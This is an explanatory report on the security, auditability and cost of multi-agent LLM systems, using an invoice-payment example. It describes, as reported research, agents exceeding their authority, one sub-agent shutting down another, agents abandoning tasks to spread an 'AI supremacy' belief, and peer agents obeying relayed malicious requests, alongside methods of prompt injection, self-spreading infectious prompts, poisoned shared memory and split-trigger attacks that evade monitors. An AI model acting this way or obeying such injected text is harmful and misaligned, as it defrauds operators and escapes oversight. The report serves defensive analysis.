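# Security, auditability and cost of multi-agent large language model systems

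## What is a multi-agent system, and what does one more agent add?

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that share a task, each running on a large language model and each able to affect what the others do. Programmers use such systems to write and review code, and companies use them in finance and supply chains. They appeal to users because several agents can work at once, each on a part small enough to handle well. But each added agent also costs more money and creates new ways for the work to go wrong.

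A large language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token at a time. A token is about three quarters of an English word, and vendors bill for both input and output by the token. The context window is the text the model has in front of it, which consists of its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents it has opened. Every file the model reads stays in the context window, which slows its responses and raises the token bill, according to *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a guide to the programming assistant from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

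A language model on its own can only write text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how the model suggests a list of steps and the user has to carry them out, for example by opening the calendar and sending the email. Tools let the model get these steps done without the user. A tool is a function, such as a database search or a bank transfer, that the model calls by writing a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software carries out the request and puts the result into the model's context window. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next step until it finishes.

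### An invoice assistant

Take a company that receives invoices by email and wants software to pay them. A single agent could do the whole job with access to the mailbox, the supplier records and the bank account. The multi-agent version uses four agents:

- The orchestrator divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results.
- The email reader opens the mailbox and extracts the supplier, the amount and the account number from each invoice.
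- The records agent looks up the supplier and the purchase order in the company's database.
- The payments agent sends the money.

The email reader, the records agent and the payments agent are sub-agents, which means each receives its task from another agent. Delegation is passing a task to another agent, often along with some of the sender's permissions.

In current products, one model usually delegates to another by writing it a message. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes how this works in Claude Code. A sub-agent normally starts with a fresh context window and does not see the main conversation. The main agent writes a message summarising the task, the sub-agent works from that message and its own standing instructions, and only its final report comes back. If the invoice assistant worked this way, the orchestrator would see only the email reader's account of a supplier's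 email, and anything the email reader left out would be lost to the other agents too.

Agents can also affect each other through shared memory, such as a file, database or task list that more than one of them can use. If the records agent marks a supplier as verified in a shared file on Monday, the payments agent may act on that entry on Friday, even if the two have never exchanged a message.

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, defines a system as multi-agent if it has at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another, whether through messages, shared memory, joint decisions or delegated actions. All four agents could therefore run on the same model and still count as four. Asking one agent the same question five times and keeping the most common answer does not qualify, nor does a pipeline in which a single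 agent plans, criticises and checks its own work. The distinction matters when looking for the cause of a failure. If the email reader would have fallen for the same trick while working alone, its interaction with the other three agents did not cause the failure.

### Star, chain and mesh

A system's topology is the pattern of which agents can message which others. In a star, every message goes through the orchestrator, so the email reader cannot message the payments agent directly. In a chain, the orchestrator starts the email reader, which passes its findings to the records agent, which passes them to the payments agent. In a mesh, any agent can message any other.

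If each pair of agents that can exchange messages counts as one link, a star or chain of *n* agents has *n* − 1 links, and a mesh has *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

| Agents | Links in a star or chain | Links in a mesh |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 9 | 45 |
| 20 | 19 | 190 |

A fifth agent therefore adds one link to the invoice assistant if it is a star and four if it is a mesh.

This measure is crude, partly because it leaves out shared memory. If every agent in a star has write access to the same folder, any of them can influence any other, even without a direct message link. The measure also treats all links as equal. As Yang and colleagues point out, security depends on what authority an attacker can reach through an agent as well as on which agents the attacker can reach. In the mesh, the agent that reads strangers' email can write directly to the agent that moves money, and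 that link probably deserves more attention than the other five together. More links do not always mean more danger, since an added agent can also act as a check on the rest.

### What vendors offer today

Claude Code supports both star and mesh arrangements. Its ordinary sub-agents report to the agent that started them. By default up to 20 can run at once, and they can start sub-agents of their own, up to three layers below the main conversation. A user can also ask for a chain, in which the main agent passes each sub-agent's result to the next.

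The mesh is a separate feature called agent teams. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes it as experimental, and it is off by default. One session acts as the lead. Each teammate has a mailbox and can message the others directly, and the teammates usually share a task list from which they can claim work. Anthropic recommends starting with three to five teammates for most jobs and warns that each additional teammate adds coordination overhead.

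For developers who build their own products, Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* documents a hosted service in which one agent delegates to others, which cannot delegate further. At most 25 sub-agent threads can run at a time. The delegating agent can also write a small program that runs many agents in the background and combines their results. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes an equivalent in which a root agent starts a tree of sub-agents. The tree has no fixed limit on its depth or total number of sub-agents, but by default only three are active at once. The sample code in OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* turns the feature on with one setting in a single request.

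Several of these products can add an agent without anyone asking for one. Claude Code delegates on its own when a task matches a sub-agent's description. Anthropic cautions that when agent teams are switched on, a team can form during ordinary delegation, and Claude Code does not ask the user to confirm the launch. OpenAI says that ChatGPT, at its highest effort setting, can also hand suitable work to sub-agents unprompted. The number of agents running may therefore differ from the number in the operator's design.

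The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, is an open standard that lets independent agents find one another, delegate tasks and exchange results. The invoice assistant might use MCP to reach the supplier database and A2A to query a supplier's billing agent.

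Both protocols are in wide use. The main software kits for the Model Context Protocol get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to its maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Under A2A, an agent publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it, so other agents can delegate to it without a human arranging the handover. Some of the agents in a system may therefore belong to somebody else.

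### Why a model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the system, and indirect when the attacker plants it in something the system will later read. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant, who has no access to the recruiter's system, hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may obey. For the invoice assistant, any email that arrives in the mailbox could carry such an instruction.

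David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 to warn security staff against treating this problem like an older one in databases. For years, attackers typed commands into web forms and databases ran them. Programmers can fix that completely by sending commands and data separately, so the database never treats what a customer typed as a command. That fix isn't available for a language model, which receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of them.

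Telephone networks used to have the same flaw. They carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling the right tone. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how a 1980s standard fixed this by moving the control signals to a channel callers could not reach. A language model has only one channel for both instructions and data. Developers can train it to prioritize their instructions, or mark which passages are data. These measures make an attack harder but do not create a boundary, and David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed the way programmers fixed the database problem.

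He advises treating the model as "inherently confusable" and limiting what it can do when someone confuses it. He repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Anyone can email the invoice assistant, so the agent that reads the email should have no more power over the bank account than a stranger has. A single agent with access to both the mailbox and the bank login breaks this rule. The four-agent version can follow it in principle, which is an argument for splitting the work. That argument holds only if the email reader's reports cannot steer the payments agent.

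### A fifth agent

Suppose the company adds a contracts agent, which compares each invoice with the terms the supplier agreed to. It may well catch overcharges that the other four agents miss, but adding it has other effects too.

Adding an agent also adds decisions to get right. The orchestrator has to decide whether an invoice needs a contract check, what to put in the delegation message, and which figure to use if the contract and the purchase order disagree. The message is easy to get wrong because the contracts agent does not receive the earlier conversation. If the finance director mentioned a new discount that morning, the contracts agent will not have that information unless the orchestrator passes it on or it appears in a file the agent reads. In a mesh, the contracts agent must also choose which of its four peers to notify about a problem.

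The contracts agent reads contracts that outsiders helped write, so it opens a second route for indirect prompt injection, besides the mailbox. Its reports also become input for one agent in the star and up to four in the mesh. To address this risk, Anthropic's Claude Code scans each sub-agent's report before the main agent reads it, flags text that imitates system messages or mentions certain permission settings, and adds a header with a notice that nothing in the report carries the user's authority. Anthropic says the scan does not judge whether the content is malicious.

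The contracts agent needs at least a login for wherever the company keeps its contracts, and it may end up with many more credentials. In Anthropic's hosted service, all the agents in a session share the same files and stored credentials. The operator can limit an agent defined in advance by declaring only the MCP connections it needs, but an agent that the orchestrator creates on the spot gets the orchestrator's tools and connections. Anthropic lets the orchestrator create such agents by default. Inheritance is common in other products too. Claude Code teammates generally start with the lead's permission mode, even if that mode skips permission checks altogether. Sub-agents in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, inherit the user's current sandbox policy (the limits on which files and network connections a program can access), according to OpenAI's *Subagents*.

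Each contract check adds at least a task message and a report to the log, plus every tool call in between. These entries may be stored separately from the rest. Claude Code, for example, writes a separate transcript file for each sub-agent and deletes it after 30 days by default. An auditor who asks in March why the company paid a January invoice could find that the contracts agent's transcript has been deleted.

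Finally, the company pays for another context window. It pays for the contracts agent's standing instructions and the delegation message before the agent opens any contracts, then for the contracts themselves, and then for the orchestrator to read the report. Anthropic tells users of agent teams to expect token costs to rise in proportion to the number of teammates. In a mesh, messages between agents add to these costs, since a warning the contracts agent sends to the four other agents takes up space in four context windows.

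## How does hostile text enter and travel between agents?

Splitting the invoice assistant into separate agents does not by itself keep a stranger's email from influencing payments. Hostile text can reach the agent that moves the money indirectly, through summaries, shared files and delegated tasks, and at each handover it tends to lose the details that would show where it came from. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) attributes this to people building systems in which agents exchange messages and trust each other with no checks in between.

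### One email, six points

Yang and colleagues identify six points in a run where security can fail: admission, message transfer, shared state, transfer of authority, joint decision, and detection. Suppose an attacker sends the invoice assistant a forged invoice in a real supplier's name. It contains the attacker's account number and text meant to make a model treat the change of account as already agreed.

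Admission is the point where outside material enters the system. The mailbox accepts email from anyone, so admitting this one breaks no rule. The email reader extracts the supplier, the amount and the account number as usual. If it passes on only those three items, the other agents never receive the sender's address, even though the mail server has it.

At message transfer, the email reader reports to the orchestrator, which now receives the content from another agent in the system instead of from an outside sender. The orchestrator may also misread the purpose of the report. The email reader was only supposed to copy out some figures, but the orchestrator may take its report as confirmation that the supplier has changed banks.

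*Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) explains why a language model is bad at preserving the origins of text. Ordinary software can label a piece of data and track it through a program. A language model mixes all its inputs at every layer, so its output doesn't show which source a given sentence came from. The paper argues this from how models work and gives no measurements. It discusses agents that belong to different organisations, but the mixing is the same inside one company. The software around the model can log that the email reader opened an outside email before writing its report, but not which parts of the report came from that email.

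Next, the records agent saves the new account number in the supplier file, which is shared state. An agent that opens the file a month later finds what looks like the company's own record. Unless the records agent also noted where the number came from and why it changed, a claim from one email is now recorded as fact.

The orchestrator then transfers authority by telling the payments agent to pay. The finance director authorised payments to real suppliers for real purchases, but the delegation message contains only an amount and an account number. It omits the limits on what the director approved (the scope). Yang and colleagues trace a similar route in a published test, where outside content passes through trusted agents until one that can run code or send email acts on it. Each step can look valid to the agent that takes it, so the violation becomes clear only to someone who follows the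 origin and the authority through the whole run.

Some companies would add a joint decision, for example by requiring both the records agent and the contracts agent to approve large payments. But if both check the account number against the altered supplier file, both will approve. Their judgements aren't independent, because both rely on the same forged email.

Detection covers monitoring and intervention at any of the other points. The invoice and the transfer each look ordinary on their own, so checking only incoming mail or only the bank account would miss the fraud. To catch it, a monitor has to connect the two before the money leaves. Even a full trace (the recorded sequence of messages, model calls and tool calls) may not show that connection. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that evaluate multi-agent security. Twenty used full traces, and only one of those twenty also reported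 which events depended on which.

### Repetition by a trusted peer

A model may reject an instruction in a stranger's email and then follow the same instruction when another agent passes it on. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) cites an experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues in which models complied with every malicious request from a peer agent, including models that had resisted the same request when it reached them directly. This is probably because a sub-agent has to take instructions from other agents to be useful.

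In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) gave an early demonstration of hostile text spreading from agent to agent. Their text made each agent that read it copy it into its own output, which the next agent then read. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, compared text that copied itself with text that did not, and varied how much of the message history each agent could see. The text spread even when agents could not see all of each other's messages.

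Later work found more resistance, at least to persuasion. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had six agents share a coding project and gave one of them, which could only send messages, an ideology to spread. They counted another agent as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the ideology at the end. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless enthusiasms spread more easily. Haiku agents, for example, took up whale welfare and began writing code to translate whale calls.

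Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions made the agents almost completely immune. The infectious messages also took a fair amount of work to make, because the researchers had a language model revise them over several generations and kept the versions that spread best. But Papadopoulos and colleagues, unlike Lee and Tiwari, were trying to persuade agents to adopt a belief, and a model can recognise and decline such an attempt. A false account number in a routine report involves no such persuasion, so their results are only weak reassurance for the invoice assistant.

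Peers can also mislead a group without stating anything false. Yang and colleagues describe work in which a series of individually truthful reports led the group to a false conclusion. Tone may matter too. In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, which proposes additions to an industry list of threats, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) give the example of an agent whose confident language leads a checking agent to approve faulty work. They offer this as a scenario to plan for and did not measure how often it happens.

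### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and uses it on behalf of someone who lacks it. Cai and colleagues note that Triedman and colleagues described attacks on multi-agent systems in these terms. In the invoice assistant, neither the attacker nor the email reader can access the bank. The payments agent can, and it sends the money because the orchestrator asked it to.

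This mechanism can work even when the hostile text doesn't persuade any agent. By the time the request reaches the payments agent, it may contain only an amount and an account number, with no suspicious wording to detect. Labels on messages, such as the notice Claude Code adds to sub-agents' reports, are only a partial defense. If the orchestrator relies on a report despite its label and writes a new task for the payments agent, that task comes from the orchestrator, which has authority to delegate.

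Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe two related failures, again as scenarios. In one, a checking agent inherits permissions meant for other agents and starts carrying out tasks itself. In the other, a planning agent has a task carried out despite the checker's objections. Either failure would remove a safeguard that still appears in the system's design.

Distance from the outside world gives the payments agent some protection. Papadopoulos and colleagues repeated their coding experiment with the infected agent able to message only one other agent, which could then message the rest. The ideas spread much less, mostly because they failed to pass from that agent to the rest, although they did in some trials. But the researchers had developed the messages in a system where the infected agent could reach everyone, so an attacker who prepared for the longer route might do better.

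### Influence that outlasts its source

Deleting the forged invoice would not correct the supplier file. Any agent that reads the file would still use the attacker's account number and might copy it into new summaries and reports.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Morris-II, the best-known experiment of this kind, which used email assistants that save incoming messages and retrieve relevant ones when they write new emails. An assistant stored a hostile email, later retrieved it, and reproduced its text in an outgoing message along with private details from its user's mailbox. The recipient's assistant then stored that message. The test used 2,000 emails by 20 Enron employees and followed the text for 20 steps. Assistants using Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied the text and leaked data almost every time, while the success rate fell to 64% with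 Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models are now old, and the private details went to the next people in the chain, not back to the attacker.

The assistants in Morris-II saved every email automatically, so hostile text got into memory without an agent choosing to keep it. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a harder case, in which agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost everything except their files. An idea lasted only if agents chose to write it down and pass it on, and some ideas lasted for ten steps.

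The number of agents infected by such an idea grows if each one infects more than one other on average. An infected agent that meets *k* new agents and infects a fraction *p* of them infects *k* × *p* on average, so *k* must be greater than 1/*p*. With *p* at 0.2, each infected agent has to meet more than five others, which is a lot for the invoice assistant but not for an agent in an open network of thousands.

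The ideas often changed as they spread, because each agent retold them in its own words. One message began by promoting American dominance and ended up stressing the agents' dependence on Linux and a common type of processor. The altered versions spread just as well as the originals. An attacker who needs a precise instruction to survive therefore has a harder job than one who only wants to cause disruption. However, ideas lasted better when agents copied them word for word.

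Newer attacks have used more kinds of storage. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) lists attacks that travel through group chats, altered configuration files, and files that agents reopen on a schedule. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) also describes an attack called Agent Smith, in which doctored images spread through the memories and conversations of agents that can process images.

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that shared memory makes an attack much harder to undo than it would be in a single-agent system. The company would have to find every file, summary and task that drew on the forged invoice. Yang and colleagues say researchers have studied this kind of recovery much less than how attacks spread.

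### What new agents inherit

An agent that starts another can pass on its memory as well as its permissions. Cai and colleagues examined this in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent. They mostly kept its default settings but turned on command-line access, which lets agents run programs on the computer.

In one test, the main agent was given a rule to read out the contents of a particular file whenever it saw a certain keyword. It was then told to create a sub-agent to tell jokes about history, in a request that didn't mention the rule. When the file was changed and the sub-agent was given the keyword, it read out the new contents. An attacker's instruction in the main agent's memory could pass to a sub-agent in the same way. If every new agent receives a full copy of its parent's memory, one hostile instruction in the main agent will reach every agent created afterwards, however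 many layers down.

Permissions passed to sub-agents just as freely. The researchers told a sub-agent with an unrelated job to run a disguised program and set it to start at every login. It did both, and OpenClaw blocked neither action. In another test, a sub-agent that reported the price of Bitcoin shut down a second sub-agent when asked, although it had no authority over the second one. An attacker who could do the same might shut down an agent that checks the others.

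Removing a hostile instruction from an orchestrator's memory does not necessarily remove it from sub-agents that have already copied that memory. Cai and colleagues derive this from their formal model of how agents inherit memory. Their experiment tested a slightly different case, in which a main agent checked a shared file and recorded it as safe while a sub-agent overwrote it. The file was still recorded as safe, and neither agent learned what the other had done.

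Cai and colleagues reproduced all four failures with models from MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI. They conclude that the fault is in OpenClaw's design, since changing the model did not help. Their comparison with two other open-source systems, Agent Zero and Hermes, supports this. Both start each sub-agent from a description of its role instead of a full copy of the parent's memory, so hostile text passes down only if the parent includes it. Neither has the kind of long-running sub-agent that shut down its sibling in OpenClaw. But neither strictly limits a sub-agent's tools to those its role requires, and in both, a running sub-agent can miss a later correction.

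These tests show that the failures are possible, but they don't measure how often an outside attacker could cause them. The researchers gave the agents their instructions directly, assuming an attacker had already taken over one agent. Operators should also check what their product copies between agents. In Claude Code, a sub-agent starts with a fresh context window, so the keyword trick fails unless the main agent repeats the rule in its message or the sub-agent reads the rule in a file.

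### Harmless fragments that combine

Someone who saw the original email or instruction might spot the attacks described so far. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies an attack split into two parts that each look innocent. One part is a trigger phrase in the user's request. The other is a hidden addition to the instructions of one agent, which may belong to another company. The attack works only if the part of the request containing the trigger phrase reaches the agent with the altered instructions.

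They simulated a system in which one agent splits up a request and sends the parts to other agents, one of which the attacker has altered. To find out whether the combination was really to blame, they ran the attack with both fragments, with each fragment alone, and with neither. These are the results for GPT-5-mini:

| Routing bias | Neither | Trigger phrase only | Altered instructions only | Both |
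| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0.0 | 0% | 3% | 2% | 22% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 4% | 3% | 51% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 5% | 3% | 73% |

At the highest setting, the two fragments together succeeded in 73% of trials. Neither fragment alone succeeded in more than 5%, so testing them only separately would have made the system look almost safe. A larger open model, Llama 4 Scout, showed the same pattern, with a 69% success rate when the fragments were combined.

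Routing bias is the amount the trigger phrase adds to the probability that a request goes to the altered agent. In the simulation, a request about an account already has some baseline probability of going to that agent, and the total is capped at 100%. Much of the rise down the last column therefore comes from how the researchers set up the routing. A real orchestrator might respond to the phrase more weakly or not at all, in which case the 22% in the top row is the more relevant figure.

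The fragments were not always harmless on their own. False activations were common in some tests on smaller models, although Arif and colleagues describe them as near zero. In one arrangement with Mistral-7B, the altered instructions succeeded in half of the trials without the trigger phrase and in all of them with it. An attack counted as successful if the altered agent produced a special marker word, so the experiment did not measure actual theft or damage. The attacker also needs to control both the user's request and another agent's hidden instructions, which takes much more access than sending an email.

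### Which routes have evidence behind them

Yang and colleagues sort published attacks into eight routes and list representative works for each. The table counts the works they treat as primary evidence, meaning those that passed peer review or had at least ten citations. One work can count towards several routes.

| Route | Works listed as primary evidence |
| :- | :- |
| Manipulation of group decisions | 13 |
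| Spread and persistence | 11 |
| Leaks of information between agents | 11 |
| Harmful combinations of inputs | 10 |
| Misuse of delegated authority | 10 |
| Manipulation of message routes or roles | 7 |
| Interference with shared resources | 1 |
| Lasting redirection of goals | 4, all on neighbouring questions |

The strongest evidence shows that hostile text can spread between agents and that a dishonest agent can sway a group. Different teams have found both, using different models and set-ups.

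Only one listed work directly tests interference with shared resources. In the attack it tests, called CORBA, agents fall into a blocked state and pass it on to others, which stops useful work across the network. It also seems plausible that an attacker could flood the invoice assistant with email until it used up its token budget or overwhelmed the monitor. But Yang and colleagues found little systematic evidence on deliberate exhaustion of resources or on failures of the components that control and monitor the agents.

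Lasting redirection of goals is hard to demonstrate because agents often do worse or wander off task without any attack. Yang and colleagues would require a study to name the protected goal, then show that interaction between agents pushed the system beyond what its operator allowed. Papadopoulos and colleagues come fairly close to meeting this standard. Some of their Gemini agents dropped their coding tasks for the AI supremacy cause and wrote files to keep it going. But serious escalation was rare. The agents went as far as sending commands to the cloud service's internal settings in only one of 20 trials. Agents with no task or identity of their own were also easier to convert, so the results are less worrying for an agent with an assigned job, such as processing invoices.

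Yang and colleagues point out that laboratory success does not show how common any of these attacks are in practice. Of the 44 evaluation works they examined, 42 allowed no agents to join or leave during a run, and the other two allowed only limited creation of new agents under one administrator. Attacks that depend on newly created agents, or on agents from other companies, have therefore been tested much less than the totals in the table suggest.

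## How do failures compound as agents call one another?

Adding an agent to a system makes a forged invoice more likely to succeed if one agent's mistake is enough, and less likely if the invoice has to get past every agent in turn.

Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step fails with probability *p* independently of the others, and any failure ruins the result. All the steps succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the system fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If each step fails 5% of the time, a five-step task fails 23% of the time and a ten-step task fails 40% of the time. At that rate, the four-agent invoice assistant would get 19% of invoices wrong. Adding the contracts agent would raise this to 23% if its work is one more step that must succeed.

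When an attack has to get past every agent in a chain, the probabilities of getting past each one multiply. If three agents each pass the attack on half the time, it gets through all three 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). A fourth such agent would reduce this to about 6%.

The same agent can help stop one attack and make another easier. The contracts agent may notice that the account number on a forged invoice differs from the one in the contract, but it also gives attackers a second place to insert hostile text. The operator can therefore tell little about risk from the number of agents without knowing, for each kind of failure, whether a lapse by one agent is enough to cause it.

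One ordinary mistake is often enough to make the whole task fail. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) explains that agents working on different parts of a task provide no redundancy, because each part has to succeed. If the email reader copies an amount wrongly, the records agent cannot correct it without reading the email itself. Several agents doing the same part could catch each other's mistakes, but the company would pay for the same work several times.

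Some designs avoid making every agent essential. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents publish what they find to a shared store and never wait for one another. Performance kept improving up to 128 agents. When the researchers added an agent that returned only error messages to a group of seven working agents, the group's score stayed at 19.4%. However, the broken agent published nothing, so the test doesn't show what would happen if an agent published plausible false claims and others built on them.

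### When agents fail together

Both calculations assume that agents fail independently, which is unlikely if they have much in common. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, point out that agents running on the same model and prompt often make the same mistakes. Shared sources, such as the altered supplier file, have a similar effect.

Liu and colleagues use a simple model of shared failure. With probability *ρ* (rho) all the agents succeed or fail together, and otherwise they act independently. They apply it to majority votes, but it also shows what happens to the two calculations above:

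| *ρ* | Five steps, each failing 5% of the time: chance that at least one fails | Three agents, each passing on an attack half the time: chance that all do |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 0 | 23% | 12.5% |
| 0.25 | 18% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 31% |
| 1 | 5% | 50% |

Shared failures lower the figures in the middle column because more of the mistakes fall on the same tasks, leaving more tasks without any. They raise the figures in the last column, and when *ρ* reaches 1, three agents stop no more attacks than one would. A company that adds a checking agent for security should therefore care a great deal whether that agent shares a model, a prompt or a source with the agents it checks. An attacker can also search for text that exploits a shared weakness, so a value of *ρ* estimated from ordinary mistakes may be too low for attacks.

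### Errors that agents pass on

Information can also get lost or distorted between agents, even if each agent does its own part correctly. Liu and colleagues model this as a small chance that the recipient misreads a yes-or-no message. Suppose the email reader has a 90% chance of correctly judging whether an invoice is genuine, and each handover has a 5% chance of flipping the answer. The answer is then right 86% of the time after one handover, 82% after two and 79% after three. Longer messages should lose less information but take up more of the recipient's context window. Liu and colleagues tested their theory in simulations, not on real language models, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

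Repetition can also make an error more credible. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted an error in the instructions of the agent at a system's entry point and measured the share of agents that adopted it. In chains, the error spread one agent at a time. In a more connected system, an agent may receive the same error from several neighbours, and each repetition makes the agent more likely to adopt it.

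If each neighbour that holds an error convinces an agent with probability *q*, then *k* such neighbours convince it with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ, which has the same form as the formula for a task with many steps. At *q* = 20%, four neighbours convince the agent 59% of the time. Cutting links between agents reduces this exposure but also slows the spread of useful information. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* cites studies in which moderately sparse communication worked best.

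### Where extra agents helped and where they hurt

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured the net effect of extra agents on real tasks. Their revised preprint of April 2026, which preceded a journal version, reports 260 combinations of model, task and architecture, up from 180 originally. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which newer models have since overtaken. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

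- Independent agents work separately, and software joins their answers together without comparing them.
- A centralised team is a star, in which an orchestrator directs three sub-agents and reviews their work.
- A decentralised team is a mesh, in which three agents debate over several rounds.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets sub-agents message each other.

None of these is a chain, so the study does not directly test the formula for a task with *n* steps. The results depended heavily on the task. This table gives the single agent's average success rate and the change in that rate for the worst and best kinds of team:

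| Task | Single agent | Worst team | Best team |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 35% | +57%, independent | +81%, centralised |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | −35%, independent | +9%, decentralised |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 63% | −11%, independent | +6%, decentralised |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | −70%, independent | −39%, hybrid |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | −15%, independent | −2%, hybrid |
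| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | −19%, centralised | +2%, independent |

The changes are relative, so −70% on the Minecraft task means the success rate fell from 57% to 17%. The software and command-line tests used only 20 problems each, so small differences there mean little.

To explain the contrast, Kim and colleagues examined traces from the finance and Minecraft tasks. A single agent could craft a Minecraft item in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. In the finance task, a single agent worked through its sources one at a time and did not search widely enough, whereas a team could research several at once.

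Averaged over all six tasks, most teams did about as well as the single agent. The single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time, compared with 47.7% for decentralised teams, 46.3% for centralised teams and 45.2% for hybrid teams. Only the independent agents, at 37.0%, were clearly worse.

The teams needed far more turns than a single agent. Kim and colleagues report coordination overhead of 58% for independent agents, 263% for decentralised teams, 285% for centralised teams and 515% for hybrid teams. These percentages match the increase in reasoning turns, which rose from 7.2 per task for a single agent to 44.3 for a hybrid team. Turns also grew faster than the number of agents. The curve they fitted to their data implies that doubling a team from three agents to six would nearly triple the turns.

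The paper describes the comparison as matched at about 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, but the match cannot have covered every token, because centralised teams succeeded almost as often as the single agent yet had only a third as many successes per thousand tokens. The messages between agents probably account for much of the difference.

Orchestrators removed some errors by checking agents' work. In 16% to 25% of cases, single agents left out earlier information that they needed, compared with 8% for centralised teams. But teams made errors that a single agent cannot make, such as agents misreading each other's messages or disagreeing about who should do what. The rate of these coordination failures was 1.8% in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules for communicating.

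### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents help little or do harm once a single agent solves more than about 45% of a task's problems. This makes sense because a capable agent leaves fewer mistakes for others to fix, while the overhead of coordination remains. They call this result their most robust finding, but the statistical support is weaker than that suggests.

The most robust predictor in the analysis is the single agent's success rate, which has a positive effect (p = 0.004), so tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for a team too. Only the interaction between the single agent's success rate and the number of agents could provide evidence for a threshold. Its effect is in the expected direction, but it is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for correlation between results on the same benchmark (p = 0.105). The finding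 that teams struggle on tasks with many tools also loses significance after this adjustment (p = 0.205).

A low success rate for a single agent does not guarantee that a team will do better. Single agents did about equally badly on the finance and command-line tasks, but centralised teams did much better than single agents on the finance tasks and worse on the command-line tasks. The 45% figure makes it reasonable to test a single agent first, but it isn't enough to decide whether to use a team.

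Kim and colleagues also tested their predictions on three newer models in the web research task. The best team raised success from 45% to 48% with GPT-5.2, from 36% to 50% with Gemini 3 Pro, and from 34% to 48% with Gemini 3 Flash. The models that had done worse alone gained more, as the threshold would suggest. But for each model, their formula wrongly predicted that a hybrid team would do best.

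### What the 17.2 figure measures

The most quoted numbers from this study are its error-amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams. These are not ratios of failure probabilities, so the first does not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) makes this mistake, which is understandable because the original study's abstract states that independent agents "amplify errors 17.2×".

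Kim and colleagues define two factors. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and they put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The ratios calculated from their average success rates are similar or slightly lower. The single agent failed 53.4% of the time and the independent agents 63.0%, a ratio of 1.18. For centralised teams the ratio was 1.01.

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, which estimate from the tokens in each run's trace how much extra work arises when coordination between agents fails. Decentralised teams scored 7.8 and hybrid teams 5.1. Kim and colleagues do not give a formula for this measure, so it is hard to check or interpret. It is also odd that independent agents score highest for failed coordination, since they do not communicate.

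The figure of 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates, because 17.2 times the single agent's failure rate of 53.4% would be over 900%. Banu also proves that such a ratio cannot exceed the number of agents, which was three in the independent teams. This follows from the formula for a task with *n* steps, since 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ is never more than *n* × *p*.

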